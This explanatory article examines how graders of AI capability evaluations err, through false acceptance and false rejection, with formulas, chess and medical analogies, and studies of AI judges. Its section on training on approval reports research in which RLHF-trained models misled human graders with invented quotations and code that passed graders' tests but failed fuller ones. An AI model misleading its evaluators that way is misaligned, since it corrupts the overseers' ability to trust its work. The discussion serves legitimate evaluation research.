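# How Grading Bias Shifts as AI Capability Pulls Further Ahead of Graders

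## What are the two errors a grader can make, and what is claimed about them?

A capability assessment tests what an AI model can do. Assessors give the model a series of tasks, and a grader decides which of its outputs are right. The grader can be a human expert, a second AI model, a suite of software tests, or a written answer key. The model's score is the share of outputs that the grader marks as right. Grading bias is the difference between that score and the true success rate, which is the share of outputs that are actually right.

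The direction of the bias may depend on the capability gap, meaning how far the model's ability on a task exceeds the grader's. One claim is that graders are too generous to a model near their own level and too harsh on a model far above them. If so, tests for dangerous abilities would at first exaggerate the danger and later miss it.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, write that safety cases (structured arguments that an AI system is safe) often assume a model probably cannot do harm with a capability it failed to show in testing. They reply that testing sets only a lower bound on what a model can do, because a model that fails might have succeeded if it had been run in a better way. On one cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a class of software flaws. With new supporting software, it exploited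 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. A perfect grader would not have prevented that underestimate, which came from how the testers ran the model. Grading error is a separate problem that can make even the lower bound wrong, because a success proves an ability only if the output the grader passed was correct.

### Which tasks reveal the truth

Ground truth is whether an output is in fact right, independently of the grader's opinion. Some tasks supply it almost for free. A chess game ends in a win, a loss or a draw under rules that need no interpretation. A program either runs or crashes, and a stopwatch shows how fast it runs. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks*, from a research institute that tracks AI progress, recommends optimization tasks partly for this reason: a test of how far a model can speed up numerical software has a human baseline, but scores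 can keep climbing past it. (Whether a program does what its user wanted, on inputs nobody tried, is harder to establish, and a test suite is a grader that can err like any other.)

For many other tasks, researchers treat the labels that people assign as the truth. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) contrasts games with tasks such as judging whether a text is positive or negative, where the true labels may be unobservable. A model that reads the text better than the people who labeled it will sometimes disagree with them, and each disagreement lowers its score.

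Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give several reasons why the truth can be unavailable to a grader. A forecast can't be checked until the date arrives. A court that jails a suspect never finds out whether he would have offended again if released. In chess, anyone can see who won the game, but no human can reliably say whether a particular move by a superhuman engine was a mistake.

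Often the obstacle is cost or delay. Someone could carry out a research plan to see the results, or follow a patient for years to learn whether a diagnosis was correct, but assessors who need a score this month ask an expert instead. Similarly, every step of a long proof is on the page, but checking them all may take more time than anyone is willing to spend.

### One proof, three markers

A grader makes a false acceptance when it marks a wrong output as right, as when a student passes a model's proof that has a hole in it. The false acceptance rate, *a*, is the share of wrong outputs that the grader accepts. Selden and Selden's *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts* reports a study of a similar task. Eight undergraduates, most of them future mathematicians or mathematics teachers, each read four student-written arguments that claimed to prove that if 3 divides *n*², then 3 divides *n*.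 They tended to look at surface features, and their ability to tell a proof from a non-proof was very limited. Weber (2008) says they initially did no better than chance, but improved as the interviewers asked them reflective questions.

An expert who grades the same proof will usually find the gap. Professional mathematicians sometimes disagree about whether a proof is valid, even on fairly simple material, but they know enough to test each step, whereas the student judges by appearances.

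A false rejection occurs when the grader marks a right output as wrong. For example, the model might submit a correct proof that uses a method the expert has never seen. She marks it wrong because some steps look unjustified to her and the overall plan resembles nothing in the literature. The false rejection rate, *r*, is the share of right outputs that the grader rejects. Since *a* is calculated only from wrong outputs and *r* only from right ones, a grader can have high rates of both errors. Their combined effect on the score depends on how many right and wrong outputs the model produces.

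False rejection happens to human authors too. Gauss had found nine imaginary quadratic fields, a type of number system, in which every number factors into primes in only one way, and he conjectured that there were no others. In 1952 Kurt Heegner, a scholar who never held a university post, published a proof, but mathematicians did not accept it. According to Patterson's *The life of Kurt Heegner*, several of them went back to the paper only after Harold Stark and Alan Baker had solved the problem in 1966, and found that it was sound.

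Heegner's case shows that capable graders can reject correct work for years, but it is weaker evidence about why they do so. His paper had gaps, and so did older work it relied on. He had also spent many years in electronics, and a later review of the paper, on the mathematics portal MaRDI, describes him as an outsider in mathematical circles. Graders could have rejected the proof because they had doubts about the gaps or about him, even if they were able to understand it.

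### The argument as three claims

The argument about AI models says that the capability gap determines which error dominates. It consists of three claims that can stand or fall separately:

1. Near the grader's level, false acceptance dominates, because flawed but fluent work gets through.
2. Far above the grader's level, false rejection dominates, because the grader does not recognize solutions that are right but new.
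3. As models improve, assessments of dangerous capability therefore move from false alarm to false reassurance.

A false alarm here is an assessment that overstates the danger, and a false reassurance is one that understates it. Both terms apply to the conclusion of a whole assessment, while false acceptance and false rejection apply to a verdict on a single output.

For fluent but flawed work to pass, the model has to write better than it reasons, so that its flawed work looks like good work. Graders also have to rely on surface features when the substance is hard to check, as Selden and Selden's undergraduates did. Weak grading alone is not enough, because a grader who marks proofs by tossing a coin passes half of the wrong ones but also rejects half of the right ones. The claim therefore holds only if graders lean toward acceptance, or if wrong outputs are so common that more of them are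 accepted than right outputs are rejected.

The claim about unrecognized solutions also requires that the model's best answers differ in kind from anything the experts would have proposed. *Strong uncontainability*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a person from the 10th century who considers how to cool a house. He might suggest diverting a stream through the living room, but he could not suggest an air conditioner. Even with an exact blueprint, he would not expect the machine to work, because he does not know how pressure relates to temperature or that electricity can drive a compressor. The entry defines an agent as strongly uncontainable if it can find strategies that an observer would not expect to succeed even after hearing them described in full.

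The definition applies only if nobody has told the observer the relevant background facts. A model that explains the physics along with the blueprint might persuade its grader. According to the entry, the property also varies by domain, since no amount of intelligence yields a surprising strategy at tic-tac-toe. The 10th-century observer could also check whether the machine works by standing in front of it once somebody had switched it on. So false rejection on a large scale requires that the grader lacks the background, the model does not or cannot supply it, and nobody tries the solution out.

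It also depends on how graders react to work they cannot follow. A grader might reject such work, but she might equally defer to a model with a good record and pass everything, in which case a wide gap would produce false acceptances. Even a model far more capable than its graders can be wrong. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine far stronger than any human, and found a position from a master-level game in which its recommended move was a blunder that a grandmaster would have been right to object to. After the move, the engine's own estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68% to zero.

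Assessments will drift from false alarm to false reassurance only if both grading claims hold on the tasks that assessors use to test for danger. Those tasks must depend on judgement, unlike breaking into a test computer, where the computer's state shows whether the model succeeded. Assessors must also read a low score as a sign of safety, which Barnett and Thiergart warn against. The claim is restricted to capability assessments because in a propensity assessment, which tests what a model tends to do, passing flawed work can itself hide a danger. The same model may be level with its graders in one field and far beyond them in another, so any drift need not happen in every field at once.

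### Grandmasters as graders

In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, the researcher David Manheim argues the point about unrecognized solutions with a thought experiment. In 1970, the chess program Mac Hack VI could win some tournaments but could not compete with grandmasters. Assessors could have measured progress by having grandmasters grade the programs' moves. He thinks the grades would have matched the programs' real strength for decades. By the late 1990s the method would have stopped working, because the moves grandmasters preferred were no longer always the winning ones. Ten years later, when every engine was better than the best humans, the grades would have been meaningless.

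Chess programmers tried something close to this. The Bratko-Kopec test of 1982 consists of 24 positions, each with an accepted best move. Half test tactics and half test the handling of pawns. In *The Bratko-Kopec Test Recalibrated* (1993), Benn and Kopec gave the test to six commercial programs, awarding a full point when a program's choice after two minutes matched the accepted move. Four of the six also had ratings from games against other machines. The test put these four in the same order as the games did, apart from one tie, although its ratings were about 170 to 260 points higher. The test therefore ranked programs well around the level of a strong club player or a master, much as the thought experiment supposes.

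By 1989, scores on the Bratko-Kopec test already matched playing strength less closely among the top programs. Marsland's *The Bratko-Kopec Test Revisited* collected results from entrants to that year's World Computer Chess Championship. Cray Blitz found 20 of the 24 moves and Deep Thought found 17. Yet Deep Thought won all five of its championship games, while Cray Blitz scored three and a half points from five, according to a table in Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*. Deep Thought was also the first machine to beat a grandmaster in regulation play. A gap of three positions and a record of five games are thin evidence, and Marsland still judged that the best programs did better on the test overall. The mismatch also doesn't prove that the answer key was wrong. Deep Thought may have chosen worse moves in the positions it missed, and a test of only 24 positions can fail to track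 playing strength even if every answer in its key is correct.

A chess endgame is a cleaner example of mistaken human judgement. Players had long taken it as an axiom that when a king and rook defend against a king and queen, the rook must stay close to its king. Then the programmer Ken Thompson computed perfect play for every such position. As Regan recounts, the tables showed that the rook could often leave the king's side, harass the attacker and delay its capture for up to 31 moves. In 1978 Thompson challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne to win the endgame against his program. Browne failed at his first attempt. After extensive study he tried again and succeeded on the last of the 50 moves the rules allowed. A grader who applied the axiom would have marked down moves that the tables prove were correct.

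Answer keys are even harder to interpret with later engines. In *Strategic Test Suite (STS)*, the chess blogger jomega ran the engine Stockfish 14 on 1,500 positions for three seconds each, and on 220 of them the engine did not choose what he calls the "supposed best move". A mismatch with the key was good evidence that a weak program in 1982 had made a mistake. But when an engine outplays every human, either the engine or the key could be wrong, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

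Chess escaped the problem because game results measure strength. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated *x* points above an opponent is expected to take a share of the game points equal to 1/(1 + 10^(−*x*/400)), which is just under 76% for a 200-point lead. Engines play one another and the results move their ratings up or down, so no person has to judge the moves. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023), a Swedish list built this way, put the engine Wasp 6.5 at 3433 after its first 242 games.

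The method is limited because, as Regan points out, games between computers do not connect to the human rating system. Wasp's figure therefore cannot be compared directly with the human record of 2882. Games between engines show which engine is better and by how much. Measuring how far an engine is from human players requires some other comparison, and the notable matches between humans and machines over 40 years amount to only a few hundred games.

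Manheim worries about fields that have no such contest. He exempts mathematics, which people can check, and concentrates on medicine. When the best humans and the model both get full marks, the test cannot show how far ahead the model is, although the model's score doesn't fall. His cancer scan example describes a case where it does. Suppose a model detects a tumour that no doctor can see. If doctors' readings are the answer key, the correct diagnosis counts as an error, and the model scores lower than the doctors because it detected something they missed. If the patient developed a visible cancer a year later, somebody could go back and find that the model was right, but he thinks this comparison is unlikely to happen.

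Treatment is the harder case. A model might recommend a drug that is inadvisable according to current medical knowledge but would work better. Manheim expects that doctors would reject the suggestion, though he offers this as a thought experiment and gives no data on how often they would. If they did, the patient would never receive the drug, so no outcome could show that the grade was wrong.

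## When does a graded score come out too high, and when too low?

Whether a score comes out too high or too low depends on the grader's two error rates and how often the model is right.

Write *p* for the true success rate. Right outputs make up a share *p* of the total, and the grader passes 1 − *r* of them. Wrong outputs make up the remaining 1 − *p*, and the grader passes *a* of those. The graded score *m* is the sum of the two:

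*m* = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

Subtracting *p* gives the bias:

*m* − *p* = (1 − *p*)*a* − *pr*

The first term is the share of all outputs that are falsely accepted, and the second is the share that are falsely rejected. They cancel when *p* = *a*/(*a* + *r*). The score is too high when *p* is below this balance point and too low when *p* is above it.

Suppose a grader accepts 30% of wrong outputs and rejects 10% of right ones, so the balance point is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. If each model produces 1,000 outputs, the errors work out as follows:

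| True success rate | False acceptances | False rejections | Graded score | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 240 of 800 | 20 of 200 | 0.42 | +0.22 |
| 0.50 | 150 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| 0.75 | 75 of 250 | 75 of 750 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 30 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 0.84 | −0.06 |

The grader is the same in every row. The overestimate becomes an underestimate only because a better model produces fewer wrong outputs for the grader to accept and more right outputs for it to reject. This change therefore doesn't prove that graders have stopped understanding the model's work.

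The size of the bias is more informative. The bias is at most +*a*, when the model is always wrong, and at least −*r*, when it is always right. In the example, a perfect model would still score 0.90, which would not look weak. An underestimate large enough to be falsely reassuring requires a high false rejection rate, which means graders must often fail to recognize good work.

### The same formula in medicine

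Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen showed in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease, and gave a correction.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a health survey in East Africa. Of 225 pregnant participants who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. In a separate validation study, the test missed 5.9% of infections and gave a false positive for 3.1% of uninfected people. Those rates put the balance point at about 34%, so the test overstates how common HIV is in any group where fewer people than that have it. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, but its standard error was 3.7 percentage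 points.

Even a false positive rate of 3.1% matters in the survey, because it applies to nearly everyone surveyed. The same problem arises when graders test for an ability that a model rarely shows. Almost all the outputs are wrong, so even a careful grader can pass more wrong outputs than the model produces right ones.

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply the formula to AI judges with the same error rates of 0.30 and 0.10, and find the same change of sign at 0.75. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from the same equation, which it calls the "classical misclassification relationship". Lee and colleagues assume that people can tell whether a response is right, and treat human verdicts as ground truth. The formula doesn't need that assumption, but working out *a* and *r* requires some source of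 truth.

### Graders that carry no information

The formula for the score can also be written as *m* = *a* + (1 − *a* − *r*)*p*. This is a straight line that runs from *a*, for a model that is never right, to 1 − *r*, for one that is always right. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy* that its slope, 1 − *a* − *r*, is Youden's J, an established measure of how well a medical test separates the sick from the healthy. In the worked example the slope is 0.6, so when the true success rate rises by 70 percentage points, from 0.20 to 0.90, the score rises by only 42 points.

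If *a* + *r* = 1, the slope is zero and every model gets the same score. This happens when a grader tosses a coin or accepts everything, because such a grader is as likely to pass a wrong output as a right one. The coin-tosser gives every model about 0.50, which overstates a model that is right 20% of the time and understates one that is right 90% of the time. A grader who knows nothing about the subject can therefore still overrate weak models and underrate strong ones.

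Real graders can come close to this. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had AI judges mark answers to biology questions from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For the judge Mistral Large, the estimated slope was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, and the uncertainty interval for Gemma included zero. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw scores put it 12.7 points behind because the judge underestimated Gemma and overestimated Qwen. This result covers only one subject and two models, but it shows that a grader's error rates can depend on which model's answers it is marking.

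A steeper slope doesn't guarantee a more accurate score. Collot and colleagues compare two judges that looked for policy violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which were real violations. They prefer the judge with a slope of 0.61 to the one with 0.49 because it better preserves the differences between models. But the preferred judge flagged 196 responses, which is further from the true count than the other judge's 116. Slope matters most for ranking models, but a safety assessor checking whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold also needs the level to be right.

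### When the grader's error rates move

So far the error rates have stayed fixed while the model improved. If the model's mistakes instead become harder to spot, and *a* rises from 0.30 to 0.60 while *r* stays at 0.10, the balance point moves up to about 0.86. The grader then overstates the success rate of any model that is right less than about 86% of the time. If *r* rises to 0.60 and *a* stays at 0.30, the balance point drops to about 0.33, and a model that is right 90% of the time scores 0.39 instead of the 0.84 it would get at the original error rates.

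The balance point depends only on the ratio of the two error rates. If both rates double, it stays at 0.75 and the bias doubles at every success rate. The direction of the bias therefore depends on which error rate grows faster in proportion and on how hard the tasks are for the model.

Comparisons between models are very sensitive to such changes. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) works through a case in which a judge accepts 5% of wrong outputs and rejects 10% of right ones. A new version of a system raises the true success rate from 63% to 65%. If the judge rejects 13% of the new version's right outputs instead of 10%, the score falls by a quarter of a percentage point even though the system has improved.

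Medical testing offers one reason to expect error rates to move, though not in the direction that would support the argument. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains that tests mostly misclassify people close to the diagnostic threshold. In its simulations, as a disease became more common, the test missed a smaller share of the sick and wrongly flagged a larger share of the healthy. If grading worked the same way, a better model's right outputs would be more clearly right, so *a* would rise, and its remaining mistakes would be nearer misses, so *r* would fall. These changes would push the balance point up and work against an underestimate.

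The effect is not universal even in medicine. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about one in three of which showed a significant link between how common a disease was and how well the test performed. The analogy also assumes that errors cluster around borderline cases. But a grader may mark a brilliant solution wrong because she lacks the background to follow it, even though the solution is not borderline.

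*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a pattern closer to the argument's. The study used several AI models as judges, treating each one's answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key for other models. Each judge tended to overstate the accuracy of models less accurate than itself and understate the accuracy of models more accurate than itself. A judge marks a wrong answer as right when it has made the same mistake, and rejects a right answer whenever its own answer is wrong. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random.

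This is evidence that a grader can overrate weaker models and underrate stronger ones, but the set-up makes false rejection unavoidable because the judge compares the model's answer with its own without evaluating any argument for a different answer. A grader who reads the model's reasoning might recognize a solution she could not have found herself.

### A stronger model or harder tasks

A model can pull further ahead of its graders while the tasks stay the same, or while assessors choose harder tasks to keep up with it. *p* rises in the first case but may stay low in the second, and the bias formula then gives a different answer.

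Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, provide a convenient way to see the difference. They place models and benchmarks on one scale and predict a score from the gap between the model's capability *C* and the benchmark's difficulty *D*:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *α* is a constant for each benchmark that sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Estimated capability is 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. The formula was fitted to published scores, which can contain grading errors of their own, so using it for the true success rate is only an illustration.

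On a benchmark with *α* = 1 and a difficulty of 1.60, GPT-4 would be right on 50% of the tasks, GPT-5 on about 74%, and a third model that improved on GPT-5 by as much as GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 on about 89%. The grader from the worked example would overstate GPT-4's accuracy by 10 percentage points, get GPT-5's almost exactly right, and understate the third model's by about 6 points. But if the assessors raised the difficulty in step with each model, all three would be right half the time, and the same grader would overstate each model's accuracy by 10 points, even though the models improve by the same amount in both cases.

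Assessors usually keep a benchmark for a while, then replace it with a harder one. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes a "benchmark treadmill", in which a fixed set of questions becomes less informative as capability rises, and points to the move from the language benchmark GLUE to SuperGLUE. If the grader's error rates stayed the same, the bias would fall as each benchmark aged, possibly below zero, and jump back up when a harder one replaced it. The drift from false alarm to false reassurance could therefore start over with each new benchmark.

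Some recent benchmarks are hard enough to keep *p* very low even for the strongest models. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* selected 68 unsolved mathematical problems from a list of 652. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. It had to write its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so wrong proofs should almost never pass. If people with the error rates of the worked example had graded the attempts instead, the score would have been about 32%, and more than nine-tenths of the accepted proofs would have been wrong. Epoch AI has since listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, with or without AI, so the benchmark won't stay this hard.

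Changing the model or the tasks can also change the grader's error rates. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that AI graders had more trouble detecting stronger models' mistakes and rejected more right answers on harder problems. A stronger model is right more often (higher *p*), which lowers the bias, but the grader misses a larger share of its mistakes, which raises it. Harder tasks make right answers rarer (lower *p*), which raises the bias, but the grader rejects a larger share of them, which lowers it.

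On the same tasks, then, the score can switch from too high to too low, as the argument predicts, without any change in the grader, and a rising false rejection rate would make the underestimate larger. The prediction is much less secure on hard tasks. When a model is right 20% of the time, it produces four wrong outputs for every right one, so the score is too low only if the false rejection rate *r* is more than four times the false acceptance rate *a*. That is impossible when *a* is 0.30, because *r* cannot exceed 1. Even a grader who rejected every right output would accept enough wrong ones to give the model a score of 0.24, which is higher than its true success rate of 0.20.

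## Why do graders accept flawed work from a model near their own level?

Graders accept fluent but flawed work when they can't check every step and judge the work by how it reads. In 2024, *Evaluating language models for mathematics through interactions* warned mathematicians that a model's compelling prose could keep them from noticing errors, and told them to beware of lazy checking.

### Judging by the surface

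*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested which planted errors readers would catch in model-written explanations. Each of the 400 scenarios combined an image and a short text with a model's moral verdict and step-by-step reasoning. The researchers removed a necessary step from some versions of the reasoning and added a contradiction or an invented detail to others. Each of 800 online workers read one explanation and answered whether the reasoning contained an error.

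The readers flagged 69% of the explanations with contradictions and 66% of those with invented details, but only 39% of those with a missing step. They wrongly accepted about 61% of the explanations with a missing step and wrongly flagged 15.5% of the sound ones, so they did lean toward acceptance, which the argument depends on. Missing steps were the most common error the researchers found in unedited reasoning from six models.

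Confident wording, such as "definitely" or "it is evident that", cut the odds that a reader flagged an error by almost 40% compared with neutral wording. It had no clear effect on how much readers agreed with the verdict or trusted the system. Park and colleagues chose moral questions, an unusually subjective topic, partly because readers can't easily look up the answers. Mathematicians checking a proof may be less easily swayed.

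For at least one model, the visible features of an answer seem to give almost no help in spotting confident errors. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) compared confident right and wrong answers from a language model that runs on Apple devices. A classifier that used only the features a user can see scored 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model's stated confidence averaged about 99%, so it was of little use for identifying doubtful answers. Longer answers gave some warning of errors on arithmetic word problems, but none on trivia questions.

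### Mistakes that no longer show

Graders who judge work by its surface do better with weak models, whose mistakes are often visible. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu et al., 2026) compares how two models fail on 245 proof problems from undergraduate and doctoral-level mathematics. GPT-5.5-xhigh, an OpenAI model running at a high reasoning setting, failed 94 of them, and Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a weaker open model, failed 177.

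GPT-5.5-xhigh made 41 strategic mistakes, such as setting out to prove the wrong thing, and Intern made a similar number, 48. But GPT-5.5-xhigh made only 26 errors of reasoning, against Intern's 81, and left 2 proofs incomplete or wrongly cross-referenced, against 18. A grader therefore had less to notice in its failed proofs. An automatic grader produced these scores, so the counts leave out any mistakes it missed, and the stronger model may have made more of those. *Variation in Verification* found that stronger models' mistakes were harder to detect.

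Graders also can't safely save their attention for the hard questions. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024) found that questions that are easy for people tend to be easy for models too, but that making models larger and training them further had not eliminated errors even on the easy ones.

### Training on approval

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model called the reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the developers train the first model to get higher predicted ratings. Only the mistakes that raters catch lower the reward, so work with mistakes they miss is rewarded as much as correct work.

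Suppose a model produces 50 right and 50 wrong outputs, and a grader passes all the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones. Training then steers the model away from the kinds of output that fail. Suppose the 35 failing outputs drop to 10, and passing outputs replace the other 25, with the same ratio of right to wrong as before. The model now produces about 69 right outputs, 21 wrong ones that pass and 10 wrong ones that fail. It is more accurate, but the grader now passes about two thirds of the wrong outputs, up from 30%, because training mostly removed the mistakes that the grader could see.

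Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which they describe as the first systematic study of it. In one task, QuALITY, a model reads a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chooses between two answers to a question about it and argues for its choice. The graders were 35 freelancers, who had three minutes per answer. In the other task, APPS, the model writes a program to solve a problem. The graders were 10 university students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups graded outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

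| Task and training reward | False acceptance before | False acceptance after | Change in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, reward model trained on similar questions | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| QuALITY, reward model trained on general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| APPS, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

The model's correctness barely changed in any of the three. The paper's abstract gives increases in false acceptance of 24.1% for QuALITY and 18.3% for APPS. These are percentage points, and the relative increase was about 60% in both cases. The comparison is fair in one important respect, because it uses only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

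On QuALITY with the first reward model, people misjudged 58.5% of answers after training, which is worse than chance. The researchers counted "unsure" as a rejection, which may account for some of this. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 points. If about half the answers were wrong, that alone should have raised approval by about 12 points, but approval rose by only 6. People had probably begun to reject more right answers too, so they had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones as well as more lenient.

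The graders' comments suggest why they accepted flawed work from the trained models. Before training, the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which alerted graders to the error. After training, it stuck to one side, and its invented quotations and statistics were more convincing. The programs became harder to read and had fewer of the obvious crashes that graders looked for first. One trained model's program passed every test its grader wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem failed the grader's first test, even though it passed 58.3% of the full set.

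In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue that an unrealistic training set-up caused much of this. The QuALITY reward models never saw the story, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The model in training saw only the start of the story. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer. Without that information, a model can't learn to answer correctly and can only learn to persuade. On APPS, the training code cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which could explain some of the dense code.

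When they gave both models the whole story and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training with the general reward model. It had stayed near 50% in the original set-up. They lacked the resources to repeat the other two versions and did not repeat the study with human graders. Wen and colleagues told them the limited information was deliberate, because people with little time can't check long texts either.

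The critique doesn't change the finding that people accepted far more wrong answers from the trained models, but it weakens the claim that ordinary training produces such models. An experiment in the original paper also weakens that claim. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead, correctness rose and false acceptance increased much less. The harm from training on approval therefore depends on how well the people or models giving it can tell whether an answer is correct.

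*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some indirect support. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating. In a marketplace test, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. Such language can help a wrong answer pass, though its presence doesn't show that graders accepted wrong answers.

### Less time to check

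A time limit makes graders rely more on how an answer looks. Few people can read 5,000 tokens in three minutes, so the QuALITY graders had to sample the passage or trust the model's quotations. The people who set the QuALITY answer key had no time limit. A three-minute limit can thus bring a reader who would be well above a model, given an afternoon, down to roughly its level. But Wen and colleagues never varied the limit, so their results don't show how much of the false acceptance it caused. Park and colleagues found that detection rates stayed about the same when they left out the fastest responses, which suggests that haste was not the main problem in their study.

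*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two older models on scientific manuscripts with 145 verified errors. The models caught 12.1% of the errors when simply asked for a review and 22.2% when told to verify the content. Some of the false acceptance therefore came from not checking, but the models still missed more than three quarters of the errors when told to check.

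Kong and colleagues had an AI grader check each proof eight times and accept it only if all eight checks passed. On 94 proofs held out of its training, this cut false acceptance from 23% to 15% but raised false rejection from about 19% to 21%. The extra checks also lowered the balance point from about 0.55 to 0.42.

### Research ideas before and after the experiment

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) shows what can happen when ideas are carried out after they have been graded. In an earlier study, experts rated research ideas about language models and gave higher ratings to those from an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet than to those from researchers. In the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one idea, assigned at random from the topics they preferred. The AI had produced 24 of these ideas and people had written 19. The researchers spent 103 hours on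 average and wrote a short paper about the results. Then 58 expert reviewers rated the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Measure (scale of 1–10) | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
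| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

A research idea is in effect a prediction that something will work. The first reviewers had only the text, and their comments show that some assumed the experiments would succeed. That assumption was too optimistic for many of the AI's ideas. After reading the results for one method, Empathetic Cascading Networks, a reviewer noted that it did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. The first reviewers had accepted an idea that failed when tested, which is a false acceptance, although ratings on a ten-point scale don't give an exact rate of such errors.

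The second set of ratings is still a human judgement, and its reviewers paid more attention to experimental design, which could have lowered the scores of good ideas too. But tougher criteria can't explain most of the drop in the AI ideas' scores, because the human ideas went through the same process and fell only on the overall rating. Executors replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one in six of the AI projects, but the pattern remained when Si and colleagues left those out. The evidence that the human ideas ended up better is weaker, because none of the final differences was statistically significant when each idea had one average score.

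The drop in novelty ratings is odd, since running an experiment can't make an idea less original. Perhaps the first reviewers mistook an unfamiliar description for an unfamiliar idea. Their ratings were too high for the AI's ideas, and in most cases correlated only weakly with the ratings given after execution, so they were also a poor guide to which ideas would do well.

### AI graders on 888 proofs

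Kong and colleagues also tested how well 11 AI models could grade proofs. They collected 888 model-written proofs, and experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics decided which were valid, allowing small slips that an author could easily repair but not flaws that broke the argument. The table lists the errors of six of the graders and the balance points that follow from them.

| Grader | Invalid proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected | Balance point |
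|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 26.7% | 21.1% | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.0% | 33.1% | 0.51 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 51.0% | 6.0% | 0.89 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.3% | 4.8% | 0.93 |
| Claude-Opus-4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% | 0.95 |

All 11 models accepted invalid proofs at a higher rate than they rejected valid ones. These errors can greatly inflate a score. The benchmark's specialized grader found GPT-5.5-xhigh's own proofs correct on 48.9% of the doctoral-level problems. If Claude-Opus-4.8 graded those proofs with the error rates in the table, the score would be about 79%.

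Ordinary proofs would probably fool these graders less often, because Kong and colleagues kept the proofs on which a smaller AI grader had been inconsistent and dropped those that were trivial to judge. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, illustrates how much such selection can matter. On items chosen to be hard, the best models scored only 0.36 at detecting grammatical errors, where zero is chance and 1 is perfect. On items without that selection, models scored between 0.68 and 0.94. On the hard items, the models tended to let errors through, as most of the proof graders did.

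A grader's ability to write a proof also poorly predicted its ability to check one. GPT-5.5-xhigh made few reasoning errors and almost no structural errors in its own proofs, yet those two kinds of error accounted for nearly 90% of the 112 invalid proofs it accepted. Graders also sometimes rejected invalid proofs without a sound reason. When Kong and colleagues required a sound reason as well as the right verdict, the graders' average success on invalid proofs fell by 12 percentage points.

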